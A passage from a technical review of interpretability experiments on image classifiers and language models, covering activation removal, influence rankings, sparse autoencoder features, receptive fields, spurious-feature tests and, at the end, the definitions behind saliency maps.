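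In one variant, Djurisic and colleagues again removed the weakest 90% of features but gave each remaining feature a random value between 0 and 10. Accuracy was 73.51%, so most of the information about the class evidently lay in which features were strong rather than in their exact strengths.

Removal reduced accuracy far more in early layers than in later ones. ResNet-50 has four main blocks of layers, and the table shows its accuracy after 90% of the values at the end of each block were removed.

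| Where the weakest 90% were removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.13 |
| First block | 28.57 |
| Second block | 62.78 |
| Third block | 75.36 |
| Fourth block (with the rest scaled up) | 75.83 |
| Averaged channels | 74.98 |

In the four blocks, the removal came just before a step that sets negative values to zero anyway, so the network effectively lost less than 90%. Even so, someone testing the first block would often conclude that a class depends on weak features, while someone testing the third block of the same network would usually conclude that it doesn't.

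Scaling up the activations that remained after weak features were removed from the third block reduced accuracy from 75.36% to 5.21%. The network kept the same features with and without scaling, so missing evidence can't explain this drop. Later layers processed the unusually strong activations badly.

Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that removing weak activations cleans up a representation that contains more than the task needs. The results on unfamiliar pictures support this only modestly. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the intact network also accepted 58.41% of unfamiliar ones. Removal alone reduced this to 50.32%, and removal with scaling to 22.80%, so scaling seems to have accounted for most of the improvement. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) later analysed the two operations separately.

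### Strong activation and strong influence

A feature can respond strongly without affecting the class. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested how much this matters by comparing two rankings. One ranked units by average activation. The other ranked them by *influence*, the average rate at which the class output changes with the unit's activation:

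$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = h(x)}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $z_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in that layer, $g$ is the rest of the network, and $P$ is the set of pictures the experimenter averages over, such as all pictures of chainsaws.

The experiment used a layer of 4,096 units in VGG16, an older convolutional classifier. For each class, Leino and colleagues kept the units with the largest positive and negative influence on that class and set the rest to zero. They then measured recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network still labelled correctly. They repeated the test, keeping the most active units instead. The table shows the best recall for each ranking on five randomly chosen classes.

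| Class | Intact network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

As few as 1% of the units could match the intact network's recall when they were chosen by influence, but it took at least half when they were chosen by activation. With close to 1% of the units chosen by activation, the network recognised none of the class's pictures in any case tested.

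This seems to conflict with ASH, which kept 65% accuracy with only the strongest 1% of activations. But ASH ranks activations separately for each picture, while Leino and colleagues averaged them over a class. A unit that responds to almost everything can have a high average for a class without helping to distinguish it from other classes. The networks and layers also differed. Together, the two studies don't rule out ranking features by activation for a single photograph, but they make it risky to assume that the most active features are the ones that support the label.

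The reduced networks also had much higher recall than the intact network. For chainsaws, recall rose from 0.14 to 0.71, partly because Leino and colleagues searched for the number of units that gave the best recall. A set of features can therefore support a class more strongly than the full network does, presumably because support for competing classes was removed. Someone who wants to explain the network's actual decision should check that the other logits stay similar, as well as that the network still predicts the chosen class.

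In another experiment on five random ImageNet classes, Leino and colleagues switched units off from most to least influential, and the class output fell steeply. Ranking the units separately for each picture worked only slightly better than using one ranking for the whole class, which suggests that mostly the same units mattered across pictures.

### Features that only the removal switched on

Setting one activation to zero can turn another unit on. Suppose a later unit receives 3 from one feature and −4 from a second. The total is −1, so the unit outputs zero. Removing the second feature raises the total to 3 and activates the unit, although the photograph did not activate it in the unmodified network.

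Khakzar and colleagues showed how badly this can distort a search for the features behind a label. Many such searches look for a small set of units that preserves the output:

$$\min_{m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ units kept}$$

where $a$ lists the activations, $m$ contains a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to remove, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Nothing in this formula requires the kept units to have been active on the intact photograph.

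To exploit this gap, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad algorithm. It estimates each unit's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output, removes the active units with the smallest effect, then recalculates and repeats. It never removes a unit that is currently at zero, so inactive units can become active as others are removed. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 90% of the units had been removed. About 69% of the remaining units had been inactive on the original photographs.

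An algorithm designed to fail is weak evidence of how common the failure is, but an existing method, distillation guided routing, had a milder form of the same problem. It learns a gate for each unit, and about 8% of the units it kept were originally inactive, even when all the gates started fully open. When the gates started at random values, the units it kept matched the original activity less closely.

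Khakzar and colleagues also generated pictures that maximised the output of each reduced network. For a photograph of figs, sets of units chosen by their contribution to the output produced recognisable figs, while most of the sets chosen only to preserve the output produced something close to noise. A reduced network can therefore give the original answer without using the units the photograph originally activated.

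Choosing units by contribution excludes inactive ones, because a zero activation multiplied by any gradient is zero. Khakzar and colleagues then hold the excluded units at their original values instead of zeroing them, which prevents any new unit from switching on. They use this method to calculate gradients through the chosen units alone. It can't test whether the chosen units are sufficient, because the output always stays the same when every excluded unit keeps its original value.

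The basic feature-removal test is less vulnerable than these searches because it keeps only activations that were strong on the intact photograph. The problem can't arise in the last layer, since only addition follows it. Removing weak activations in an earlier layer can still activate units in later layers. An experimenter can check for this by listing the units that are active only after the removal, holding them at zero and running the test again. If the network then no longer predicts the class, the prediction depended on activity that the test had created.

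### Removing connections instead of activations

SPADE, which Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, introduced, removes the weights between units and does so separately for each photograph. It first makes a batch of altered copies of the photograph by cropping it, changing its colours and masking random parts. It runs the batch through the network and records the inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ of every layer $i$. Then it looks for a smaller set of weights that reproduces each layer's outputs as closely as possible:

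$$\tilde{W}_i = \arg\min_{W:\,\lVert W\rVert_0 \le K S}\; \lVert W X_i - Y_i \rVert_2^2$$

$K$ is the number of weights in the layer and $S$ is the share to keep. Any explanation method, such as a saliency map, can then run on the thinned network.

SPADE has to preserve the output of every layer, not just the final label, which makes it harder for unrelated units to replace the original ones. However, it thins each layer using the original inputs, so it doesn't correct for errors from earlier thinned layers. SPADE also doesn't choose connections by activation strength, so it can drop a connection from a very active unit if the next layer hardly changes, and it can keep connections that count against the class.

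Moakhar and colleagues tested SPADE on a ResNet-50 with a planted fault, where a small patch in the picture forces a particular wrong label. In one example, a heart emoji made the network label a fox as a goose. The ordinary saliency map marked large parts of the fox, while the map made with SPADE marked the emoji. SPADE reduced the average error across ten saliency methods from 8.99% to 3.45%. In a separate study of pictures that show what a unit responds to, people correctly identified the influential part of an image 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it.

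The share of weights to keep in each layer was tuned on pictures with planted patches, so some of the improvement on such pictures could come from the tuning. Moakhar and colleagues report that the settings also worked for other patches and for clean pictures, which makes this less of a concern. The most accurate version takes over 16 minutes per picture, and the fastest takes about three seconds.

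These results support the idea that connections irrelevant to a photograph add noise to its saliency map. They don't show that weak activations are noise, because SPADE doesn't select by activation.

### The 2026 dispute over strong and weak activations

Whether it makes sense to discard weak activations depends on what they represent. Cammarata reopened this question in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which returned to InceptionV1. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*, which described the unit that responds to both cats and cars.

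The leading explanation for such units was *superposition*, in which a network with too few units stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of units. On this view, researchers first have to untangle the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study units directly. According to the essay, ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas early studies of InceptionV1 had found almost none there.

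DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car unit as responding to sharp V shapes that open outwards and being suppressed by rounded shapes. Such V shapes also occur in fox faces and in some flames and jets of water. If this reinterpretation is right, a feature-removal test on a cat photograph would give the same numbers but support a different conclusion. When the unit survives the threshold, it would indicate only a V shape, which is much less specific evidence for "cat" than a cat's face would be.

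*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog units. Cammarata now regards this as ordinary generalisation, and says that no later unit recovers the supposed hidden combination. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that Cammarata's team re-examined this circuit by tracing gradients and switching units off. They concluded that the "dog" units detect symmetrical objects facing the camera and pass the signal to both car and dog circuits. Someone who switched these units off while the network processed a photograph of a car, believing that they represented only dogs, might therefore weaken the "car" response as well.

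The essay's examples of weak activations come from language models. One unit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations usually adds related meanings, and that the share of units with a single function depends on how weak an activation one still counts. If so, applying a threshold would often narrow what a feature represents rather than remove random noise.

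Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. They also found that the units had most of their effect at extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that these strong activations were the easiest to describe. The percentages don't carry over to image classifiers, but the experiment has the same logic as a feature-removal test and raises the same questions.

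One issue is how to count the units. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in each layer's selected experts, or 7.8%, and left untouched another expert that processes every token (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). With that shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under the same rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the units together, the model needed to keep 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

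The follow-up applied this limit to 23 open language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, but the number of units needed per token rose with model size in each of the four families without separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
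| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of units grew 36-fold. Whether the largest model is "sparser" depends on whether the term refers to the proportion of the network that is dispensable or the number of features a person would have to examine. The number of features seems more relevant to explaining one decision, and 286,000 is a lot to examine.

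A small average drop in performance can hide many missing features. In a discussion of sparse autoencoders, Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) had already warned that capturing only half, or even a tenth, of a language model's features might raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. The same caution applies to Goodfire's 2.9% and to ASH's small drop in average accuracy.

The choice of test data also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed harder ones, including nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A comparable test for image classifiers would repeat the removal on unusual or misclassified photographs, where weak features might matter more.

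Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support for studying individual units. They examined what units in language models add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units. A fact can therefore depend on many units even when individual units are clear, and a test that keeps only the strongest few could remove much of what the model uses.

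Other researchers objected to the essay's broader message, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepted that it remains unclear how much combinations of units matter. DeepTech深科技 also notes that superposition has theoretical and experimental support, which the essay does not overturn.

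Of these points, the uncertainty about combinations matters most for feature-removal tests. If a network represents "snout" by a particular mixture of twenty moderately active units, applying a threshold to each unit separately may destroy the feature even though it is strong.

### When the class survives and when it collapses

Suppose a photograph keeps the label "dog" after an experimenter removes the weakest 90% of the activations in one layer. The remaining 10% are enough for the label, given the replacement values and the layers that follow. The removed features may still have mattered. For example, the margin may have fallen from 8 to 1 without them. This table of four outcomes shows how the controls narrow down the possibilities.

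| Label without the weakest 90% | Label without a random 90% | Label without the strongest 10% | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | another class | another class | The strong features carry the label, and the rest can't replace them |
| dog | another class | dog | The strong features are enough, but so are the weaker ones together |
| dog | dog | dog | Support is spread so widely that strength makes little difference |
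| another class | dog | dog | Much of the support comes from weak features, while the strong ones favour another class |

When removing the weak features makes "dog" lose, those features may have contained the evidence for "dog". They may instead have been lowering the score for "cat", or their removal may have activated units that were inactive for the original photograph. The later layers may also work poorly on the altered activations, as when scaling in ResNet-50's third block ruined its accuracy.

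The logits can help distinguish these explanations. If the "dog" logit falls steadily as more features are removed, that is consistent with losing many small contributions to "dog". If the "dog" logit holds steady while "cat" rises, the removed features were more likely suppressing "cat". A sudden jump to an unrelated class suggests that the removal disrupted the network, especially if the jump doesn't occur when the features are set to resampled values instead of zero.

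Even a clear result from these experiments is about features in a layer, not parts of the picture. ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 final channels over all positions, so a test on the averaged channels can't show whether the remaining support for "dog" came from the head, the collar or the grass.

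## Linking internal features to parts of the image

A feature-removal test run before the averaging step preserves positions. It might show that a strong "snout" feature was active in the third row and fourth column of a 7 × 7 grid. The activation may depend on pixels outside the corresponding patch of the photograph, and in current classifiers it often does, so that patch is not necessarily the evidence for "dog".

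### How far an activation can reach

The *receptive field* of a unit is the part of the photograph that can affect its activation. In a convolutional network it grows with every layer. If the filters in layer $l$ are $k_l$ positions wide and layer $i$ moves its filters by a stride of $s_i$, the width of the receptive field in pixels is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

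Three layers with filters 3 positions wide and a stride of 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. In ResNet-50 the same calculation gives more than 400 pixels by the last layer, although the image is usually 224 pixels wide. So in principle every position in the last layer can respond to almost the whole image.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) distinguishes a unit's theoretical receptive field from its *effective* one, a much smaller and roughly bell-shaped area where most of the influence comes from. Counting routes through the network helps explain the shape. Along one row of pixels, three layers of width 3 give the central pixel 7 routes to the unit, its neighbours 6 each, the next pair 3 each and the two end pixels 1 each. The effective receptive field describes a unit's typical behaviour, so it doesn't identify which pixels activated the unit in a particular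 photograph.

In a vision transformer, distance matters even less. Write $t_q$ for the numbers held by the token at patch $q$. Leaving out some details, an attention step changes them to

$$t_q' = t_q + \sum_p a_{qp}\,V t_p$$

where $V$ is a learned table of weights and $a_{qp}$ is the share of attention that token $q$ gives to token $p$. The shares add up to 1, and patch $p$ can be anywhere in the picture. Suppose a token on the lawn gives 0.3 of its attention to the token at the dog's head, and that the head's message would add 10 to a "dog" feature at full strength. The feature's activation on the lawn then rises by 3, even though the lawn contains no part of a dog. Hiding that patch of lawn removes none of the pixels that caused the activation.

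Masking the object removed much of the class evidence at background positions in the transformer Swin. Karjauv found that some convolutional networks also spread evidence widely. With the object visible, its class scored highest at one or more background positions in 55.3% of photographs for EfficientNet and 55.2% for ConvNeXt. Masking the object reduced these shares to 24.6% and 34.7%. So an activation in a convolutional network doesn't necessarily describe the image patch at its position.

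### Tracing an activation back to its source

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose a method for finding the patches that produced an activation. Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. The proposed method, CaFE, works backwards from the activation instead:

1. Run the photograph through the transformer and the sparse autoencoder, and pick a feature and a token where it is active.
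2. Divide the feature's activation among the inputs that contributed to it, and repeat this layer by layer until every patch of the photograph has a score.
3. Use the highest-scoring patches to interpret the feature, wherever the activation itself was located.

Han and colleagues mainly do the division with AttnLRP, a set of rules for passing such scores back through attention. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of a large CLIP model on 500 million image patches, then applied CaFE to the model.

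A feature's most active patches may not show everything that activates it. The feature labeled "roaring face" needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Someone who looked only at its most active patches could easily have named it "open mouth", but hiding the eyes weakened it. The most active patch was even more misleading for the feature labeled "despair". In one picture, that patch was bare floor, while the scores were highest for spilled pills elsewhere. The feature responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

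Han and colleagues checked the scores with patch-insertion tests. They started from a blank picture, added patches of the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Across the layers tested, patches ranked by CaFE restored it much faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation. CaFE gave a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place. AttnLRP did better than the alternatives, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

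These tests are interventions, so they give better evidence than the scores alone. They show which patches are sufficient to activate the feature on a blank background, though such images are unusual inputs for the network. An experimenter still has to intervene on the feature to show that it affects any class.

Han and colleagues also estimated how common misplaced features are by inspecting the first 100 features in each layer and marking those whose most active patches didn't match their sources. Before layer 9, such features were rare and all belonged to the class token, but their share reached about 14% in layer 22. The paper acknowledges that these judgements were subjective. They still suggest that a feature's location is usually a fair guide to its source, though there are enough exceptions in late layers to make checking worthwhile.

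For convolutional networks, Kim, Han and Kwak trace sources with a *sharing ratio*. Let $v_j$ be the list of all channel activations at one position, and $\hat v_{i\to j}$ the part of it that comes from position $i$ in the layer before. The ratio is

$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i\to j},\, v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

If $v_j$ is (3, 4) and two earlier positions contributed (3, 0) and (0, 4), their ratios are 9/25 and 16/25. The ratios add up to 1, so multiplying them from layer to layer divides the credit for one position among the pixels. The method treats all the channels at a position as a unit, so it traces the position's contents as a whole more directly than it traces a single feature.

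### Class scores at each position

Tracing sources takes extra computation, but Karjauv's local logits, the class scores at each grid position, take almost none. On ImageNet, the correct class scored highest at 33.7% of the positions on the object for ResNet-50 and 77.3% for MaxViT. Masking everything outside the object changed this share by less than two percentage points in all five networks, so the scores at object positions depended little on the surroundings.

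MaxViT also gave the object's class at background positions in nine photographs out of ten. Mixing spreads the evidence across positions, which explains both this result and MaxViT's higher figure, so the higher figure doesn't mean that it locates objects more precisely. A position can also hold class information without contributing to the decision. Karjauv took a transformer that classifies from its class token and applied its last layer to the patch tokens instead. The correct class scored highest at 72.7% of object positions, although the patch tokens have no direct support in that network.

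Local scores can also help explain mistakes. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of the photographs correctly, but the correct class scored highest at one or more positions in 38.9%. Karjauv suggests that averaging the scores across positions often hides evidence from a small object. Some of the difference must be luck, since the correct class has 49 chances to score highest, one at each position.

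For a few classes, the background alone seems to be enough for recognition. In MaxViT, at least one background position favoured "basketball" in every basketball photograph, and in 98% of them after a mask covered the ball. Karjauv noticed that these positions often showed players and the court. These surroundings may plausibly explain the result, but in a spider photograph a mask produced a similar result by itself.

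The photograph shows a garden spider on its web. ResNet-50 predicted "garden spider" at the spider and "spider web" at positions on the web. When a mask covered the spider, several web positions next to it switched to "garden spider". Perhaps the network associates webs with spiders, and the visible spider had been suppressing that association. To test this, Karjauv used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it. If the missing spider were the cause, the web positions should have switched here too, but they stayed with "spider web". When the same mask was added to the spider-free picture, some of them switched to "garden spider" again, and changing the mask's colour made no difference.

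In this photograph, the mask caused the switch. The receptive fields at the web positions include the mask's edge, but it is unclear why that edge should favour the class of the object the mask hid. The label for the whole photograph was "garden spider" with and without the mask, so an occlusion test that recorded only the label would have missed the switch. The comparison needs only one generated picture and would be useful wherever masking an object seems to reveal a dependence on its background.

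### Removing activations by location

An experimenter can also remove activations at chosen positions instead of using masks. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) did this with 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, ten from each class. They outlined the object in each picture, then removed activations inside the outline from the network's intermediate layers, a few at a time and in random order. They did the same for activations outside the outline. On average over 50 random orders, removing object activations reduced the margin over the closest rival class more than removing background activations did.

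This result supports the common-sense view that the object matters more than the background, and the experiment gets it without covering part of the picture with a grey square. But a "background activation" here means an activation at a background position. Some of these will have responded to the edge of the object, especially in pictures only 32 pixels wide, and some object activations will have responded to the background. Comparing the two sets of activations is therefore not quite the same as comparing object pixels with background pixels.

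The researchers also looked at the activations and saw no clear difference in how often the network kept object and background features, even though their effects differed. This informal observation fits the earlier evidence that active features aren't always influential.

### Blurring a region and suppressing its feature

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares changing the image with changing the features directly. The classifier, a ConvNeXt, sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the last 7 × 7 grid of activations and picked eight features that seemed to represent recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 test patches where it was most active.

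Sharma blurred the patch where the feature was active, or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compared the result with blurring a random patch or block in the same picture. Sharma also set the feature to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions, and compared the result with suppressing a random feature. The table shows averages over the eight features.

| Intervention | Drop in correct logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
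|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the selected 3 × 3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

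Blurring the selected block lowered the logit about 46 times as much as suppressing the feature everywhere. The difference was largest for a feature that responded mainly to flap track fairings, the streamlined housings under a wing. Blurring its blocks changed 54% of predictions, while suppressing it everywhere lowered the correct logit by only 0.012.

Sharma's explanation is that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features and positions. Blurring a block of the image removes the landing gear along with everything else the network detects there, but suppressing one feature leaves the rest in place. The sparse autoencoder may also have split "landing gear" among several features, so removing one leaves close substitutes. Sharma suggests suppressing groups of related features, which would test both possibilities.

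The controls may also explain part of the difference. The photographs are cropped around the aircraft but still contain plenty of sky and runway, so a random block may miss most of the aircraft, while a selected block is usually on it. If blurring any large part of the aircraft does the same damage, using the features to choose the block adds little. Random blocks elsewhere on the aircraft would be a fairer comparison. The random-feature control is also weak, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one picture, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A better control would suppress a different feature that was equally active.

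Blur can also create unfamiliar textures, as Sharma acknowledges. The drop of 1.074 for random blocks gives some idea of this effect, though it also includes the effect of losing any real evidence in those blocks.

Suppressing a feature at one position had a tiny effect partly because ConvNeXt averages the 49 positions before it classifies, which divides a change at any one of them by 49. Suppressing the feature everywhere had about 14 times the effect of suppressing it at its most active position. No other position could have contributed more than that one, so the feature must typically have been active at about 14 positions or more. By the same reasoning, a feature that responded to Boeing 747s must have been active at more than 20 positions. These features evidently covered much of the picture, and were less like detectors of a single part than the most active patches suggested.

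Even so, the individual features were not major causes of the label. Sharma suppressed them in the last layer before averaging, where a feature can influence a class only through its own contribution to the logits. That contribution averaged about 0.1. The features were good markers of regions that affected the label, but most of those regions' effect came from other features.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, got a much larger effect from a single feature. Reducing a "blue feathers" feature changed their CLIP-based classifier's label for a photograph from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. They also tested a separate network that labels each patch of an image, which shows where a feature has its effect. Suppressing a "sand" feature at every position changed the sandy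 patches to "earth, ground" or "water" and left the others nearly unchanged.

The mathematics of the intervention is the same in both studies. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation list $x$ by adding up learned directions $d_k$, each multiplied by its feature's activation $z_k$. It never rebuilds $x$ perfectly, and Stevens and colleagues add the leftover error back, so that suppressing feature $k$ gives

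$$x' = x - z_k d_k$$

Sharma leaves the error out but measures each drop from the rebuilt activations, so the difference is again $z_k d_k$, and the disagreement must come from other choices. Stevens and colleagues present selected examples rather than averages, and their tool lets a user push a feature in the negative direction, which could have a larger effect than switching it off. Colour may also be the main difference between two similar birds, whereas an airliner has many distinctive parts.

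### Regions picked out by a feature and tested with noise

Researchers can also use internal features just to choose which regions to test. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used them to study whether classifiers rely on *spurious* features, such as the water around a duck, or on *core* features, which are part of the object.

"Salient ImageNet" used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial inputs, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, it ranked the features by average contribution to the class logit and kept the top five. Five crowd workers then judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers classified 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

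The activation map of each feature became a soft mask $m$ for 65 training images of the class. In a follow-up check, most workers agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the masks highlighted the same thing in the most and least strongly activating images of the set. Singla and Feizi then added random noise $z$ to the masked region of an image $x$ and tested ordinary classifiers on the result:

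$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the original "drake" images correctly. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points when added to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when added to core regions, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise in some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region. Averaged over all classes, however, noise reduced accuracy about as much in core regions as in spurious ones for each of the four classifiers tested.

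Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black fill because black regions would be unfamiliar to the classifiers and their masks were too rough to cover a region exactly. But a person can still see what the region contains at the noise level they used. The test therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to a disturbance in the water, which may differ from how much the water supports the label "drake". For example, noise might look like a new texture on smooth water but change patterned feathers less. The main alternative explanation, that some masks let in more noise, is less likely because Singla and Feizi found similar trends after matching the total amount of noise.

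### Real photographs with the object missing

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argued that tests with noise don't show whether a spurious feature is enough to trigger the class by itself, which they considered the most worrying question. They tested this with real photographs that contain the feature but not the object, such as a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird, so they needed no mask or fill. Several ImageNet classifiers labelled these photographs "hummingbird", including some photographs with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

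Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such features by multiplying each last-layer feature by its weight for a class and finding combinations of these contributions that varied together across the class's training images. Each combination $l$ adds an amount $\alpha_l(x)$ to the class logit. They checked combinations for all thousand classes and identified 322 spurious ones in 233 classes. They also compared this approach with Singla and Feizi's on the same network. The five highest-ranked single features for "hummingbird" all picked out similar images and none picked out the feeder, but a combination did.

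They then built a test collection, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. A classifier's score for a class is the chance that it gives a real example of the class a higher probability than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1. The collection includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong in the expected way, so it can show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

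The same paper also removes the feature inside the network. Its method, SpuFix, subtracts any positive contribution from the set $S$ of spurious combinations:

$$f_c^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_c(x) - \sum_{l\in S}\max(\alpha_l(x), 0)$$

The correction raised the average score from 0.630 to 0.763 for the network in which the features were found, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. It also transfers to other networks. For VOLO, a much more accurate classifier, the score rose from 0.882 to 0.907 and accuracy stayed at 87.1%. Subtracting support for "hummingbird" from pictures of feeders is almost bound to lower their hummingbird scores, so the small change in accuracy is more informative. It suggests that most real examples had enough other evidence to be classified correctly.

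Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, used the same test on a vision transformer with sparse autoencoders in every layer. For each of seven classes, they took one image with a known spurious feature and traced which internal features had the largest estimated effect on the class logit. For "freight car", these included a feature for graffiti. Removing one such feature per class raised the average score from 0.854 to 0.904, close to SpuFix's 0.917, and accuracy hardly changed (0.849 to 0.848). Their tracing method averages each feature over all tokens, so it can identify graffiti as a cause but can't locate it in the photograph.

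### When the two kinds of intervention disagree

Both experiments removed single features from a sparse autoencoder, but changing the image and changing the features pointed to the same cause in the graffiti experiment and not in the aircraft experiment. One likely reason is redundancy. A photograph of graffiti without a freight car has little else to support "freight car", so removing the graffiti feature affects the prediction. A photograph of a Boeing 737 shows the whole aircraft, and its windows, engines and tail can make up for a missing landing-gear feature. Another difference is that Sharma picked features that looked recognisable, while Kim, Kim and colleagues picked features with a large estimated effect on the class. Removing a feature in an earlier layer also changes every later feature that depends on it, while removing one in the last layer eliminates only its direct contribution.

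Suppressing a feature may also change the label when hiding the patch where the feature is most active changes almost nothing. For example, a "dog" feature may be most active on the lawn because attention has carried information there from the dog's head. The feature matters, but its source is elsewhere in the image, so the next step is to trace the activation back to the source pixels and hide those instead. The same pattern can occur if the fill doesn't remove the evidence, as when a blurred head is still recognisable. Checking whether the feature's activation fell when the region was hidden can help tell these cases apart. If it barely fell, hiding the region did not test that feature.

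An experimenter can also combine the interventions to measure how much of a region's effect passes through a feature. Suppose the "dog" logit is 8 for the whole photograph and 5 with the head hidden. With the head still hidden, the experimenter restores the "snout" feature to its values from the original photograph, and the logit rises to 7. The snout feature then accounts for 2 of the 3 units lost. If the logit had risen only to 5.1, the feature would have indicated the head's presence but carried little of the head's effect on the label. In the aircraft study, restoring a typical feature after blurring its block could have recovered only about 0.1 of the 4.5 units lost, judging by its effect when suppressed. One weakness of the combined test is that it gives the later layers a mixture of activations from two different pictures. It is safest near the end of the network, where few layers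 remain that could respond abnormally to the mixture.

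## Gradient and activation maps, and their controls

Most gradient and activation maps score every part of a photograph using one forward pass and one backward pass, without changing any pixels or activations. They therefore need much less computation than experiments that hide regions or restore features. But because they change nothing, anything they imply about removing a region is a prediction that still needs testing.

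### What each map calculates

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the main methods side by side. The plain gradient scores pixel $i$ by the rate at which the class logit changes with it:

$$G_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

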